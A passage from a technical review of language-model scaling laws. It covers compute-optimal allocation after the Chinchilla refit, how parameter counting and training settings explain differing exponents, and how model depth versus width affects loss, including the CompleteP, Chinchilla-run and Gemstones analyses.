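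The refit uses little more than half of the original runs, and β depends heavily on which ones it includes. Putting the five outliers back raises β to 0.452 and its standard error to 0.054, but leaves α almost unchanged at 0.345. A size exponent of about 0.35 is therefore a fairly stable reference value for dense models of ordinary shape, at least under the additive law, while the data exponent is much less certain.

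### From exponents to allocation

Minimising the additive law at a fixed compute budget gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With D = C/(6N), this becomes

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)(C/6)^β

The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With the refitted exponents the slope is 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.513, against 0.73 in the 2020 study.

This difference becomes very large over many orders of magnitude. The table applies each law to 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the compute used for Gopher. The first row uses the 2020 allocation as given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ C^0.73.

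| Law | Slope | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | 0.73 | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 |
| 2022 fit, unrounded | 0.46 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| 2024 refit | 0.513 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refit gives an optimum close to the actual Chinchilla model, whose size Hoffmann and colleagues chose using all three of their approaches. The faulty fit had made their third approach look inconsistent with the other two. If the refit is right, the 2020 allocation would reach a loss of 2.04 nats at this budget, and the best allocation could match that with about 15% of the compute.

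### Counting embeddings

Pearce and Song explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.51 mainly by which parameters are counted. They put their relation between total and non-embedding parameters into the additive law and solved for the best non-embedding size as a function of non-embedding compute. The resulting curve is not a power law, so its slope varies with model size. With the refitted constants, the slope is about 0.85 at 10⁷ parameters, 0.61 at 10⁸ and 0.54 at 10⁹, and it approaches 0.513 for very large models. They then simulated 20 models covering the 2020 study's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law. Its slope was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

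They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The slope was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. These models are tiny, but other experiments also found a higher slope without embeddings. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, two-layer transformers gave a slope of 0.74 without embeddings, while parameters and tokens grew nearly equally when embeddings were counted. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies models whose units communicate through discrete pulses. It reports a slope of 0.75 without embeddings, 0.62 when N counts the parameters used in matrix multiplications, and 0.56 with all parameters, and the three fits are equally good.

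Counting embedding parameters also affects the size exponent α. Schaeffer and colleagues note that including them raised α from 0.135 to 0.366 in Pearce and Song's analysis. An architecture law fitted to non-embedding parameters can therefore have a much lower exponent than the refit, even if its models improve with size in the same way.

### Warm-up and optimiser settings

The raw data from the 2020 study are not public, according to *Practical Scaling Laws*, so outsiders cannot refit them as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) instead approximated the 2020 study's training setup and then corrected one feature at a time. They used over 900 runs on two datasets, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters.

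Their starting point was a slope of 0.88, not 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 at a fixed batch size (the number of tokens processed per update) and then estimated what smaller batches would have given, which lowered it to 0.73. The corrections changed the slope as follows:

| Training setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output matrix counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
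| Warm-up also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Leaving out the output matrix understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its maximum. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. The best training length for a small model was often shorter than that, so small models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up. This made the best number of tokens look too high at low compute, so the best model size seemed to grow too fast as compute increased. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

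The last correction set the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, and added more smoothing in the optimiser for small batches. With the original batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 study used the same long decay for all runs. Matching the decay to each run lowered the slope by only 0.03, and the final setup reached a slope of about 0.5 with no decay. In Pearce and Song's experiments, the slope rose from 0.46 to 0.49 when each model had several matched schedules instead of one. The schedule therefore has little effect on the best allocation, although decay lowers the loss.

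In Pearce and Song's analysis, the parameter count explains the whole gap, and with the refitted constants its effect is larger than the gap. In Porian and colleagues' analysis, it explains less than half of the fall from their starting slope to 0.5. Porian and colleagues applied their corrections in sequence, so the size of each step may depend on the order. Their smallest model had 5 million parameters, whereas Pearce and Song's simulation included models with under a thousand, which consist almost entirely of embeddings. Both groups recover slopes near 0.5 at small scale, so their disagreement over how much the parameter count explains casts little doubt on the Chinchilla result.

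Training settings can affect the scaling law fitted to an architecture by changing the shape of its loss curve. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at their smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Poorly tuned small models therefore make loss appear to fall faster with scale than it really does. If a study tunes one architecture well at small sizes and another badly, that difference in tuning alone can make their exponents look different.

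### Converting loss into parameters

Architecture studies often report differences of one or a few per cent in loss. The refit can convert these into the number of extra parameters that would have the same effect. For a model with 10⁹ parameters trained on 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens, it gives

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 ≈ 2.53 nats

A 1% fall in loss is 0.0253 nats. To get it from size alone, with the number of tokens fixed, the size term must shrink from 0.357 to 0.332, which requires (0.357/0.332)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 1.24 times as many parameters. A 3% fall requires shrinking the size term to 0.281, which takes about twice as many parameters. No increase in size could lower the loss by more than 14%, because the other two terms would remain.

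This conversion does not depend much on which Chinchilla fit is right. The unrounded 2022 constants also predict a loss of 2.53 nats at this point and also equate a 1% fall in loss with 24% more parameters, although they assign 0.12 nats less to the irreducible loss and 0.12 nats more to the data term. Under the 2020 formula, a 1% fall requires only 14% more parameters and a 3% fall only 49% more, at every model size.

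Under the refit, for larger models, the same percentage fall in loss is equivalent to a larger proportional increase in parameters, because the size term is a smaller part of their loss. At 10¹¹ parameters and 2 × 10¹² tokens, a 1% fall is equivalent to having about 2.5 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed shifted the loss by roughly 0.02 nats, which at 10⁹ parameters is equivalent to 18% more parameters. The runs in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* varied less, by at most 0.003 nats, which would be equivalent to about 2.5% more.

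## Controlled comparisons of deep and wide models of equal size

A scaling law that depends only on parameter count predicts the same loss for all models of a given size, whatever their shape. Researchers test this prediction by holding the parameter count fixed and trading depth for width. For language, most of these experiments find similar losses across a broad range of shapes, and higher losses as models become very deep or very shallow. The location of this range varies between experiments, partly because researchers often trained deep models with settings that suited shallow ones.

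### How much shape matters

Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of layers ℓ and adjusted the width m to keep 12ℓm², the approximate number of non-embedding parameters, constant. The loss changed by only a few per cent while the aspect ratio (width divided by number of layers) changed by a factor of 40. In their best-known comparison, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 (aspect ratio 715) reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers of width 1,600 (aspect ratio 33). The shallow model has 1.32 billion non-embedding parameters and the deep one 1.47 billion, a difference that would change the loss by 0.8% according to their size law. With embeddings included, the totals are about 1.54 and 1.56 billion.

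A 3% gap in loss is small, but it is equivalent to 49% more parameters under the 2020 formula and about twice as many under the 2024 refit of the additive law. The 2020 formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats at this size, so 3% is about 0.07 nats, somewhat more than the 0.05 nats by which repeated runs of a small model varied. Shape had little effect compared with model size, which varied over six orders of magnitude. For a developer with a fixed budget, though, the wrong shape could waste a third to a half of the parameters.

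Kaplan and colleagues originally claimed only that performance "depends very weakly" on depth versus width "within reasonable limits", and they noted that models with fewer than two layers or with extreme shapes deviated substantially from the trend. Their result also applies only to non-embedding parameters; when they counted embeddings, the loss appeared to depend strongly on the number of layers. Later summaries tend to omit the limits. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) describes the finding as holding regardless of the depth-to-width ratio, and the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also leaves out the qualification.

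### Where the best shape lies

The best aspect ratio depends on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video and generated mathematics problems, and compared shapes at a few fixed sizes. The best aspect ratio was about 5 for images and mathematics, against about 100 for language in the earlier study. At 100 million parameters in standard layers, a ratio of 5 means about 69 layers of width 350, and a ratio of 100 means about 9 layers of width 940. Most of the non-language models had smaller feed-forward and attention parts than the language models, which may explain some of the difference. The mathematics models in the aspect-ratio test had the same layer design as the language models, so they are better evidence that the data mattered.

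Levine and colleagues argued that the best shape also depends on size, because a model's width limits how many layers it can use. Their theory uses separation rank to measure how well a network can relate two halves of its input. A function's separation rank is the smallest number of products that must be added together to reproduce it exactly, where each product has one factor that depends only on the first half and another that depends only on the second. A rank of 1 means that the function captures no interaction between the halves beyond multiplying two separate results.

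They analysed a simplified network without the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights), normalisation or non-linear activations. Each layer uses the previous layer's output three times, as query, key and value, so the number of input vectors the network multiplies together roughly triples with every layer. For depths below log₃ m, they proved that the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^ℓ, and no reasonable increase in width can make up for a missing layer. Above that threshold, the logarithm lies between about mℓ/2 and 2mℓ. Depth and width then contribute equally, because the width limits how many interactions the network can represent.

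To test this on ordinary transformers, they trained models with 6 to 48 layers and about a million to 600 million parameters. They used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. For each depth, they looked for the width at which the model began to lose to the next deeper model of equal size:

| Layers | Width at the transition | Parameters, 12ℓm² | Aspect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
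| 6 | 214 | 3.3 million | 36 |
| 12 | 308 | 14 million | 26 |
| 18 | 436 | 41 million | 24 |
| 24 | 572 | 94 million | 24 |
| 30 | 824 | 244 million | 27 |

A straight line through the logarithms of these widths gives

ln m = 5.039 + 0.0555ℓ

The width at the transition therefore doubles with every 12 or 13 extra layers. Below that width, deeper models sometimes performed worse than shallower ones, which the theory had not predicted. Levine and colleagues used the line to estimate the best depth for each model size.

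The fit is close, with an R² of 0.998, but it supports the form of the theory better than its numbers. For a width of 1,000, the theorem gives a threshold of about 6 layers, while the fitted line gives 34. The line was also fitted to only five points, with aspect ratios between 24 and 36. The strong shift towards width appears only in the extrapolation. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the line gives an optimum of 80 layers of width 13,500, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288. For a trillion parameters, it gives 95 layers of width 30,100, an aspect ratio of 317. Levine and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of about 20% in the best size for a 100-layer model. That estimate assumes that the line holds for models several thousand times larger than any at which they measured a transition.

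### Shape after fine-tuning

Of two model shapes, the one with the lower pre-training loss can do worse on the tasks people use the models for. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained over 200 configurations of T5, a transformer with separate stacks of layers for reading and writing text. They pre-trained the models to fill in missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on sets of language-understanding tasks. Pre-training loss depended on model size and hardly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but scores on SuperGLUE, one of the sets of tasks, did depend on shape.

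| Model | Parameters | Pre-training loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 layers per stack | 223 million | 1.752 | 69.8 |
| Small, deepened to 24 | 193 million | 1.783 | 71.1 |
| XL, 24 layers per stack | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 78.0 |
| Large, deepened to 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 79.3 |

In both pairs, the deeper, narrower model has the higher loss but the better score after fine-tuning. The deeper models are also smaller, so these are not equal-size comparisons, but the size difference makes their better scores more striking. Tay and colleagues recommended adding layers before enlarging anything else, up to 32 to 36 layers, where the gains in efficiency levelled off.

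In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty and colleagues (2023) held size constant within each of three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Deeper models were better at language modelling and, after fine-tuning, at handling new combinations of familiar elements. Their better language modelling did not fully explain their better handling of new combinations. Both benefits shrank quickly as layers were added. Because running time grows roughly in proportion to depth, they recommended shallower models than usual, which is almost the opposite of the earlier advice. The two recommendations rest on similar evidence of diminishing returns and differ mainly in the starting shape and in how much importance is placed on speed.

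Kaplan and colleagues had tested transfer without fine-tuning by measuring the loss of models with about 1.5 billion parameters on other text datasets, and found no effect of depth. A law can therefore accurately predict how shape affects pre-training loss and still be a poor guide to which model to fine-tune.

### Why an untuned deep model looks worse

All these comparisons depend on each shape having been trained about as well as it could be. This is hard because the best learning rate and initialisation (the size of the random starting weights) both change with shape. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum over its inputs, and a wide layer has more inputs, so the same movement in each weight changes its output more. Depth has a similar effect, since every layer adds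 a change to the vector it passes on, so a learning rate that suits 6 layers may make a 100-layer model unstable.

For most runs, Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate with a formula that depends only on parameter count. It gives about 0.0003 for every model with 1.5 billion parameters, whatever its shape. They acknowledged that the best learning rate might also depend on width, and that they might have neglected to tune the initialisation. Their comparison of shapes therefore mixes the effects of shape and imperfect tuning.

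Two models can reach similar final losses without being equally well tuned. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the irreducible loss from each training curve and rescaled the curve so that its final compute and remaining loss were both 1. Curves from well-tuned models of different sizes then coincided. When simple feed-forward networks of different widths all used the same learning rate, their curves no longer coincided, even among small networks whose final losses were virtually the same as with properly scaled rates. Such tuning errors can go unnoticed at small scale and grow as models get larger.

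### Rules for carrying settings across depth

Tuning every shape separately is expensive, so researchers look for rules that convert the best settings of a small model into good settings for a large one. The standard rule for width is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, extended it to depth with a set of rules they call CompleteP. Their base model has 2 layers of width 256. For a model w times as wide and d times as deep, the main rules are:

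| Setting | μP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the matrices inside layers | η/w | η/w |
| Variance of their initial weights | σ²/w | σ²/w |
| Weight decay (the pull of weights towards zero) | λw | λw |
| Factor applied to the final scores | 1/w | 1/w |
| Factor applied to each attention and feed-forward output | 1 | 1/d |
| Adam's stabilising constant inside layers | ε/w | ε/(wd) |

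Here η, σ², λ and ε are the values tuned on the base model. For a model with 179 layers and width 832, w is 3.25 and d is 89.5, so the learning rate inside the layers is η/3.25 and each block's output is divided by 89.5 before it is added to the residual stream.

Earlier work had proposed dividing each block's output by ℓ^a, where ℓ is the number of layers and a is between 0.5 and 1, and one group had argued that 0.5 was best. Dey and colleagues give a heuristic argument for 1. In a block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, each weight must move by about ℓ^(a−1) per step to keep the total change stable. The part of the block's change that is linear in these movements is then of order ℓ^(−a) × ℓ^(a−1) = 1/ℓ, and the part that involves their product is of order ℓ^(−a) × ℓ^(2a−2) = ℓ^(a−2). The ratio of the second part to the first is ℓ^(a−1). At a = 0.5 and 128 layers, this ratio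 is about 0.09, so the block behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, and settings tuned on a shallow model no longer fit. At a = 1, the ratio does not change with depth.

The experiments supported the argument. In models of 2 to 128 layers trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initialisation changed with depth under standard settings, μP and a = 0.5, but stayed the same under CompleteP. In longer runs of 20 tokens per parameter, all the methods were less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still gave the lowest losses.

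### How better tuning changed the measured range

Dey and colleagues compared 7 to 10 shapes at each of three sizes, with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. At the largest size, the best shape had 32 layers of width 1,984, an aspect ratio of 62. Shapes stayed within 1% of the best loss down to an aspect ratio of 38.7 (about 44 layers) under μP and 11.8 (about 96 layers) under CompleteP. Compared with μP, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the compute at the best shape and 34.4% at 179 layers.

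The better rule widened the range, but the best aspect ratio was the same under both rules. It also reduced the disadvantage of very deep models without eliminating it. The next table shows how much higher the loss was for the deepest shape than for the best one, calculated from the published losses.

| Non-embedding parameters | Shapes compared | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss, μP | Extra loss, CompleteP |
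|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 63 × 256 and 16 × 512 | 200 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 300 million | 125 × 448 and 24 × 1,024 | 200 | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 179 × 832 and 32 × 1,984 | 20 | 3.6% | 1.9% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, about half of the apparent penalty for 179 layers came from the training settings. The rest may be due to the extreme depth itself or to tuning that was still imperfect. Accuracy on a set of reasoning and reading tasks, without fine-tuning, showed the same pattern as the loss. Under CompleteP, the 179-layer model averaged 54.3% and the 32-layer model 55.2%.

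The table also shows how tuning could change a fitted exponent. The first two sizes had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. From the first to the second, the deep models' disadvantage hardly changed under μP, which would appear in a scaling law as a larger coefficient with much the same exponent. Under CompleteP the disadvantage shrank by a third, so the deep models' loss fell faster with size. Two sizes are too few to establish this difference in slope, and a change of 0.02 nats in a single run would erase it.

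Dey and colleagues argue that Kaplan's study put deep models at a disadvantage, as did the scaling rule in the Gemstones suite of McLeish and colleagues. Their own results partly support this criticism: poor tuning exaggerates the penalty for depth, but correcting μP did not make deeper models optimal. The best aspect ratio rose with model size, from 32 to 43 to 62, in the direction that Levine and colleagues predicted. Levine's line gives a ratio of about 37 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, well within the range that keeps loss within 1% of the best under CompleteP at 1.5 billion. A 1% difference in loss still matters, since it is equivalent to roughly a quarter more parameters at this scale.

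### Equal-size comparisons from 2026

The *Index SLM Technical Report* compared two models with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters and equal compute, one with 36 layers and the other with 9 wider ones. The deeper model was consistently better. With standard layers, the aspect ratios would be about 42 and 340, so the result fits the range that Dey and colleagues measured but gives little evidence about depths beyond 36. The deeper model also needs about twice as much memory for intermediate results, because that memory grows with ℓm while the parameter count grows with ℓm². Comparisons of two runs also depend heavily on their settings. In a separate test on a model with a billion parameters, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0005 gave a lasting advantage. An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), also found that models with a billion parameters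 did better with widths below 2,048, and therefore with more layers.

At larger scale, however, the evidence favors wider models. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compared models with about 7 billion parameters and found that loss was 0.12 nats higher with 64 layers than with 32. Dey and colleagues found a smaller gap between 32 and 179 layers.

The best shape also depends on how layers are connected. *Depth Memory* (2026) tests a modified transformer called LDM at several aspect ratios, with 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. LDM beat the standard design at every ratio. The smaller LDM models did best at moderate ratios, but at the larger size, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell steadily as the models got deeper. A competing design, HC, slightly beat LDM in the deepest small model but stopped benefiting from depth at 1.6 billion parameters. All the methods used the same learning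 rate at that size, which may have suited some designs better than others and so explain some of the pattern.

Comparing gains per added parameter needs care when the additions differ in size. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), a model with 12 layers of width 768 gained more per added parameter from deepening to 18 layers than from widening to 1,152. With standard layers, however, deepening adds 42 million parameters and widening adds 106 million. Because returns diminish with size, the smaller addition should gain more per parameter even if shape has no effect, by about a third under the refitted additive law. The paper warns against taking the result as a general reason to prefer depth.

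## Fits with separate terms for depth and width

A law that predicts the effect of shape on loss needs separate terms for depth and width. The simplest one replaces the size term of the additive law with a power of the width m and a power of the number of layers ℓ:

L = E + c_m/m^a + c_ℓ/ℓ^b + B/D^β

Here a and b are the exponents for width and depth. Widening the model cannot remove the extra loss c_ℓ/ℓ^b from having only ℓ layers, and adding layers cannot remove the extra loss from a narrow vector. The law has seven constants, two more than the additive law, and few published sets of runs vary depth and width enough to determine them all.

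### The best shape for a given size

Suppose that N = 12ℓm² is fixed. Making the model 1% wider means giving up about 2% of its layers. The width term then falls by a per cent of itself and the depth term rises by 2b per cent of itself. At the best shape the two changes cancel:

a c_m/m^a = 2b c_ℓ/ℓ^b

So m^a is proportional to ℓ^b. Putting ℓ ∝ m^(a/b) into the parameter count gives

m ∝ N^(b/(a+2b)) and ℓ ∝ N^(a/(a+2b))

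Both terms then shrink as N^(−ab/(a+2b)), and fitting a law in N alone would give the same exponent if every model had the best shape. The best aspect ratio m/ℓ scales as N^((b−a)/(a+2b)), so it rises with size if b is larger than a, because fewer extra layers are then enough to keep the depth term small.

If a = b = 1, the best aspect ratio is c_m/(2c_ℓ) at every size, and the loss falls with N at exponent 1/3. The width term is twice the depth term. A model whose aspect ratio is s times the best has its size-related loss multiplied by

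(2s^(−1/3) + s^(2/3))/3

A width-to-depth ratio that is off by a factor of two in either direction increases the size term of the loss by only 5 or 6%. For a model with 10⁹ parameters, whose size term is 0.357 nats under the 2024 refit, that is about 0.02 nats. The loss of such a model rises by 0.31 nats if it is ten times too wide for its depth, and by 0.18 nats if it is ten times too deep for its width.

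### Shape laws for images and particle physics

The first well-known law of this kind described image models. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For each shape dimension x (depth, width or the inner size of the feed-forward block) and compute t, they fitted

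f = αx^(−a) + (βx^b + ξ)t^(−c) + ε

The first term falls as the dimension grows, while the second rises because a larger model processes fewer images with the same compute. The best x therefore grows as t^s, with s = c/(a + b).

To find the exponents with little compute, *Getting ViT in Shape* started from a large model with 40 layers of width 1,968 and shrank one dimension at a time, so that the other dimensions would not limit performance. It used a separate sweep of small models to find a good starting shape. The whole procedure took 115 experiments. The exponent s was about 0.45 for depth, 0.22 for width and 0.6 for the inner size, so the best ratio of width to depth falls as compute grows. The submitted version of the paper gives the rule of thumb that depth should grow as width to the power 1.5, although the fitted exponents imply a power of about 2.

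The resulting model has about 400 million parameters and performed about as well as one 2.5 times its size trained with the same compute. Google later used the model's shape in PaliGemma, which takes images and text as input. The law predicts the error rate of a simple classifier trained on the model's outputs for a few labelled images per class, so its exponents are not comparable with those for pre-training loss.

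Models of particle collisions show the opposite trend. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) compared shapes at about 10, 30, 50 and 100 million parameters and found that the best aspect ratio grows roughly as √N. Since N is proportional to ℓm², this means that width grows while depth stays roughly constant. The two-term law gives this result only as a/b approaches zero.

Developers of language models often keep the ratio of width to depth constant, but *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot show that this is the best use of compute. Evidence for the practice therefore has to come from measured exponents for depth and width.

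### The fit to the Chinchilla runs

The main estimate for language comes from Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They used the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed and took each model's depth and width from Hoffmann and colleagues' published table. They dropped the 40 runs with the highest losses, mostly models early in training, and fitted the seven constants to the other 203 by least squares on the logarithm of the loss. The fitted law differs from the measured losses by 0.4% on average.

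| Fit | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fit | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Depth counted as ℓ − 2 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| 200 bootstrap refits, mean and spread | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |

The second fit leaves out two layers because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest.

The width exponent looks fairly reliable, but the depth exponent does not. Its standard error in the main fit is 0.3, while the bootstrap gives a spread of only 0.02. The bootstrap mean is also 0.2 below the main estimate, although refits to resampled data should average close to it. One likely explanation is that the solver did not reach the minimum in the refits, as happened with the original Chinchilla fit. The larger error is safer to use, but even that may be too small, because Liu and colleagues chose how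 many runs to drop based partly on the standard error of the depth exponent. Dropping more runs changed the exponents little, though.

With a = 0.98 and b = 1.2, the exponent for N at the best shape is

(0.98 × 1.2)/(0.98 + 2.4) = 0.348

The refit of the additive law gave an exponent of 0.3478 for N. Its match with the value implied by the depth and width exponents is not independent confirmation, because both values come from the same runs. The match is also a weak test of the depth exponent b, since a large error in b changes the implied exponent for N only slightly, from 0.317 at b = 0.9 to 0.369 at b = 1.5.

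The depth and width terms are hard to fit separately because the Chinchilla models cover few aspect ratios. Liu and colleagues found that depth ℓ in these models grows roughly as m^0.67, where m is width. When depth follows this trend, a depth term of ℓ^(−1.2) is equivalent to m^(−0.80), which is hard to tell apart from the width term of m^(−0.98). Raising one coefficient and lowering the other therefore changes the predictions very little, except for models that depart from the trend.

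For the same reason, the fit does not establish whether the best aspect ratio changes with model size. At the central estimates, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 when N increases a thousandfold. Within one standard error of the depth exponent, the change ranges from a fall of about a fifth to a 2.5-fold rise.

Liu and colleagues also tested the law by fitting it to a random 80% of the runs and predicting the rest. Over ten such splits, the error was 0.40%, the same as on the fitted runs. But each Chinchilla model appears at several training lengths, so nearly every held-out run has the same shape as a run in the fitted set. The test shows that seven constants do not overfit 203 runs. Comparing the law with the five-constant additive law on the same splits would be more informative, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

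Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, avoid part of the problem by fixing the exponents at 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for data, which they argue hold for all current language models. They then fit only the coefficients, and for the Chinchilla runs they get a best aspect ratio of about 64. They calculate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss (the loss above E) within 5% of its minimum when compute is well divided between parameters and tokens. The formula above gives a slightly narrower range, 24 to 157. Most GPT-3 and Pythia models are also near the optimum, which Liu and Gore find unsurprising because developers probably tried several shapes before choosing one.

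In Farseer, another family of models that Liu and Gore examine, width is exactly proportional to depth. Its losses fit the 1/3 law for N well, but they cannot be used to estimate c_m and c_ℓ separately, even with the exponents fixed.

### Why the depth exponent might be one

Liu and colleagues support their exponent with an account of what extra layers do. They considered three possibilities:

- Each layer might add a higher level of abstraction.
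- The layers might take small steps along a smooth path, so that a deeper model takes finer steps.
- Many layers might make similar, imperfect attempts at the same change, so that their errors partly average out.

To choose between these accounts, they measured how far each layer turns the vector at each position. In a Pythia model with 24 layers and 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle. The middle layers turned it by small, similar angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the remaining tokens were the first in their documents, and their vectors hardly changed in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less, by an average angle roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. That counts against the abstraction account, under which a deeper model should repeat the early layers of a shallower one and then add new kinds of layer.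 The changes made by neighbouring layers also pointed in almost unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. Models from the Qwen-2.5 and OPT families gave broadly similar results.

Averaging gives an exponent of 1. Each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the total change, with an error of about that size. If the errors are independent, their sum grows as the square root of their number, so the total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss falls as 1/ℓ. On a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². Independent errors of that size add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5, so the extra loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

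The Chinchilla estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3 is far below 3. It is also far from an exponential decay with depth, which would make the best depth grow only with the logarithm of width, as Levine and colleagues proposed.

Experiments on small networks suggest that incomplete training can also produce an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 48 layers, without attention, to imitate a 128-layer network of the same design. When the layers of the large network had independent random weights, the exponent was close to 1. When they all had the same weights, so that the path was smooth, the exponent was close to 1 earlier in training but reached 3 after full training. The Chinchilla runs stopped well before their losses levelled off, so their exponent could come from averaging or from incomplete training. The evidence for averaging comes from the directions of the changes, and Liu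 and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same signature.

### Gemstones

McLeish and colleagues built the Gemstones models to cover a wider variety of shapes than earlier sets of models. The models fall into five size groups. The smaller groups have up to five or six shapes each, and the two largest have three each: one ordinary, one wide and one deep. Every model has an expansion ratio of 4 and was trained on 350 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so each intermediate checkpoint can be treated as a finished run of that length. The public collection has more than 4,000 checkpoints.

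At equal compute the deeper models generally had lower losses. The order of the models was the same on four collections of web text, and deeper models also answered more benchmark questions correctly. The three models with about a billion parameters show what "deeper" means here:

| Layers × width | Aspect ratio | Parameters in layers | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 × 1,280 | 36 | 885 million | 1.01 billion |
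| 18 × 1,792 | 100 | 867 million | 1.05 billion |
| 8 × 2,560 | 320 | 786 million | 1.04 billion |

Accuracy rose with depth across these three models. The deepest has an aspect ratio of 36, which is ordinary for a language model, so the result mostly shows that 8 layers are too few. The deepest also has 12.5% more parameters in its layers than the shallowest, because McLeish and colleagues matched total parameter counts and the wide, shallow model uses a quarter of its parameters for the vocabulary. Under the refit, that difference lowers the loss by about half a per cent. At the other extreme, narrow models with up to 80 layers of width 256 needed about 50% more operations than the best shapes to reach the same loss.

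The ranking changed when efficiency was measured in GPU-hours, with wider models coming out ahead. The least efficient shapes then needed more than three times as many GPU-hours as the best. Much of this is due to the software McLeish and colleagues used, which split each layer's matrices across several processors. That works well for wide layers, but the layers still run one after another. They did not use pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different processors, and they warn that the GPU-hour results may not carry over to systems that do.

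Gemstones seems ideal for estimating a and b, and the first version of the study, from February 2025, fit a law with four power terms, for width, depth, parameter count and tokens. The second version, from September 2025, omits that law from the main text and the appendices. The constants of such a law are hard to estimate in any case, because there are nine of them and because width and depth almost completely determine the parameter count, which makes the effects of those three terms hard to separate.

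The second version instead examines how much a fitted law depends on the choice of runs. It focuses on the slope in N ∝ C^slope, which was 0.513 in the refit of the Chinchilla runs. McLeish and colleagues estimated this slope in two ways. One method draws a convex curve under all the loss curves and uses only the models whose loss curves touch it. The other fits the additive law.

| Runs used | Slope from the lowest losses | Slope from the additive law |
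|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Over 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

These slopes count embeddings. Leaving them out raises the first row to 0.569 and 0.714.

The additive law gives steadier estimates, but they aren't necessarily accurate. On the same runs, the two methods differ by 0.24, more than the 0.22 between the 2020 law and the refit. The jump to 0.799 occurs because the method needs models near the best size for their compute, and none remain once the shorter runs are removed. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens already has 60 tokens per parameter, three times the Chinchilla recommendation, and the smaller models have far more.

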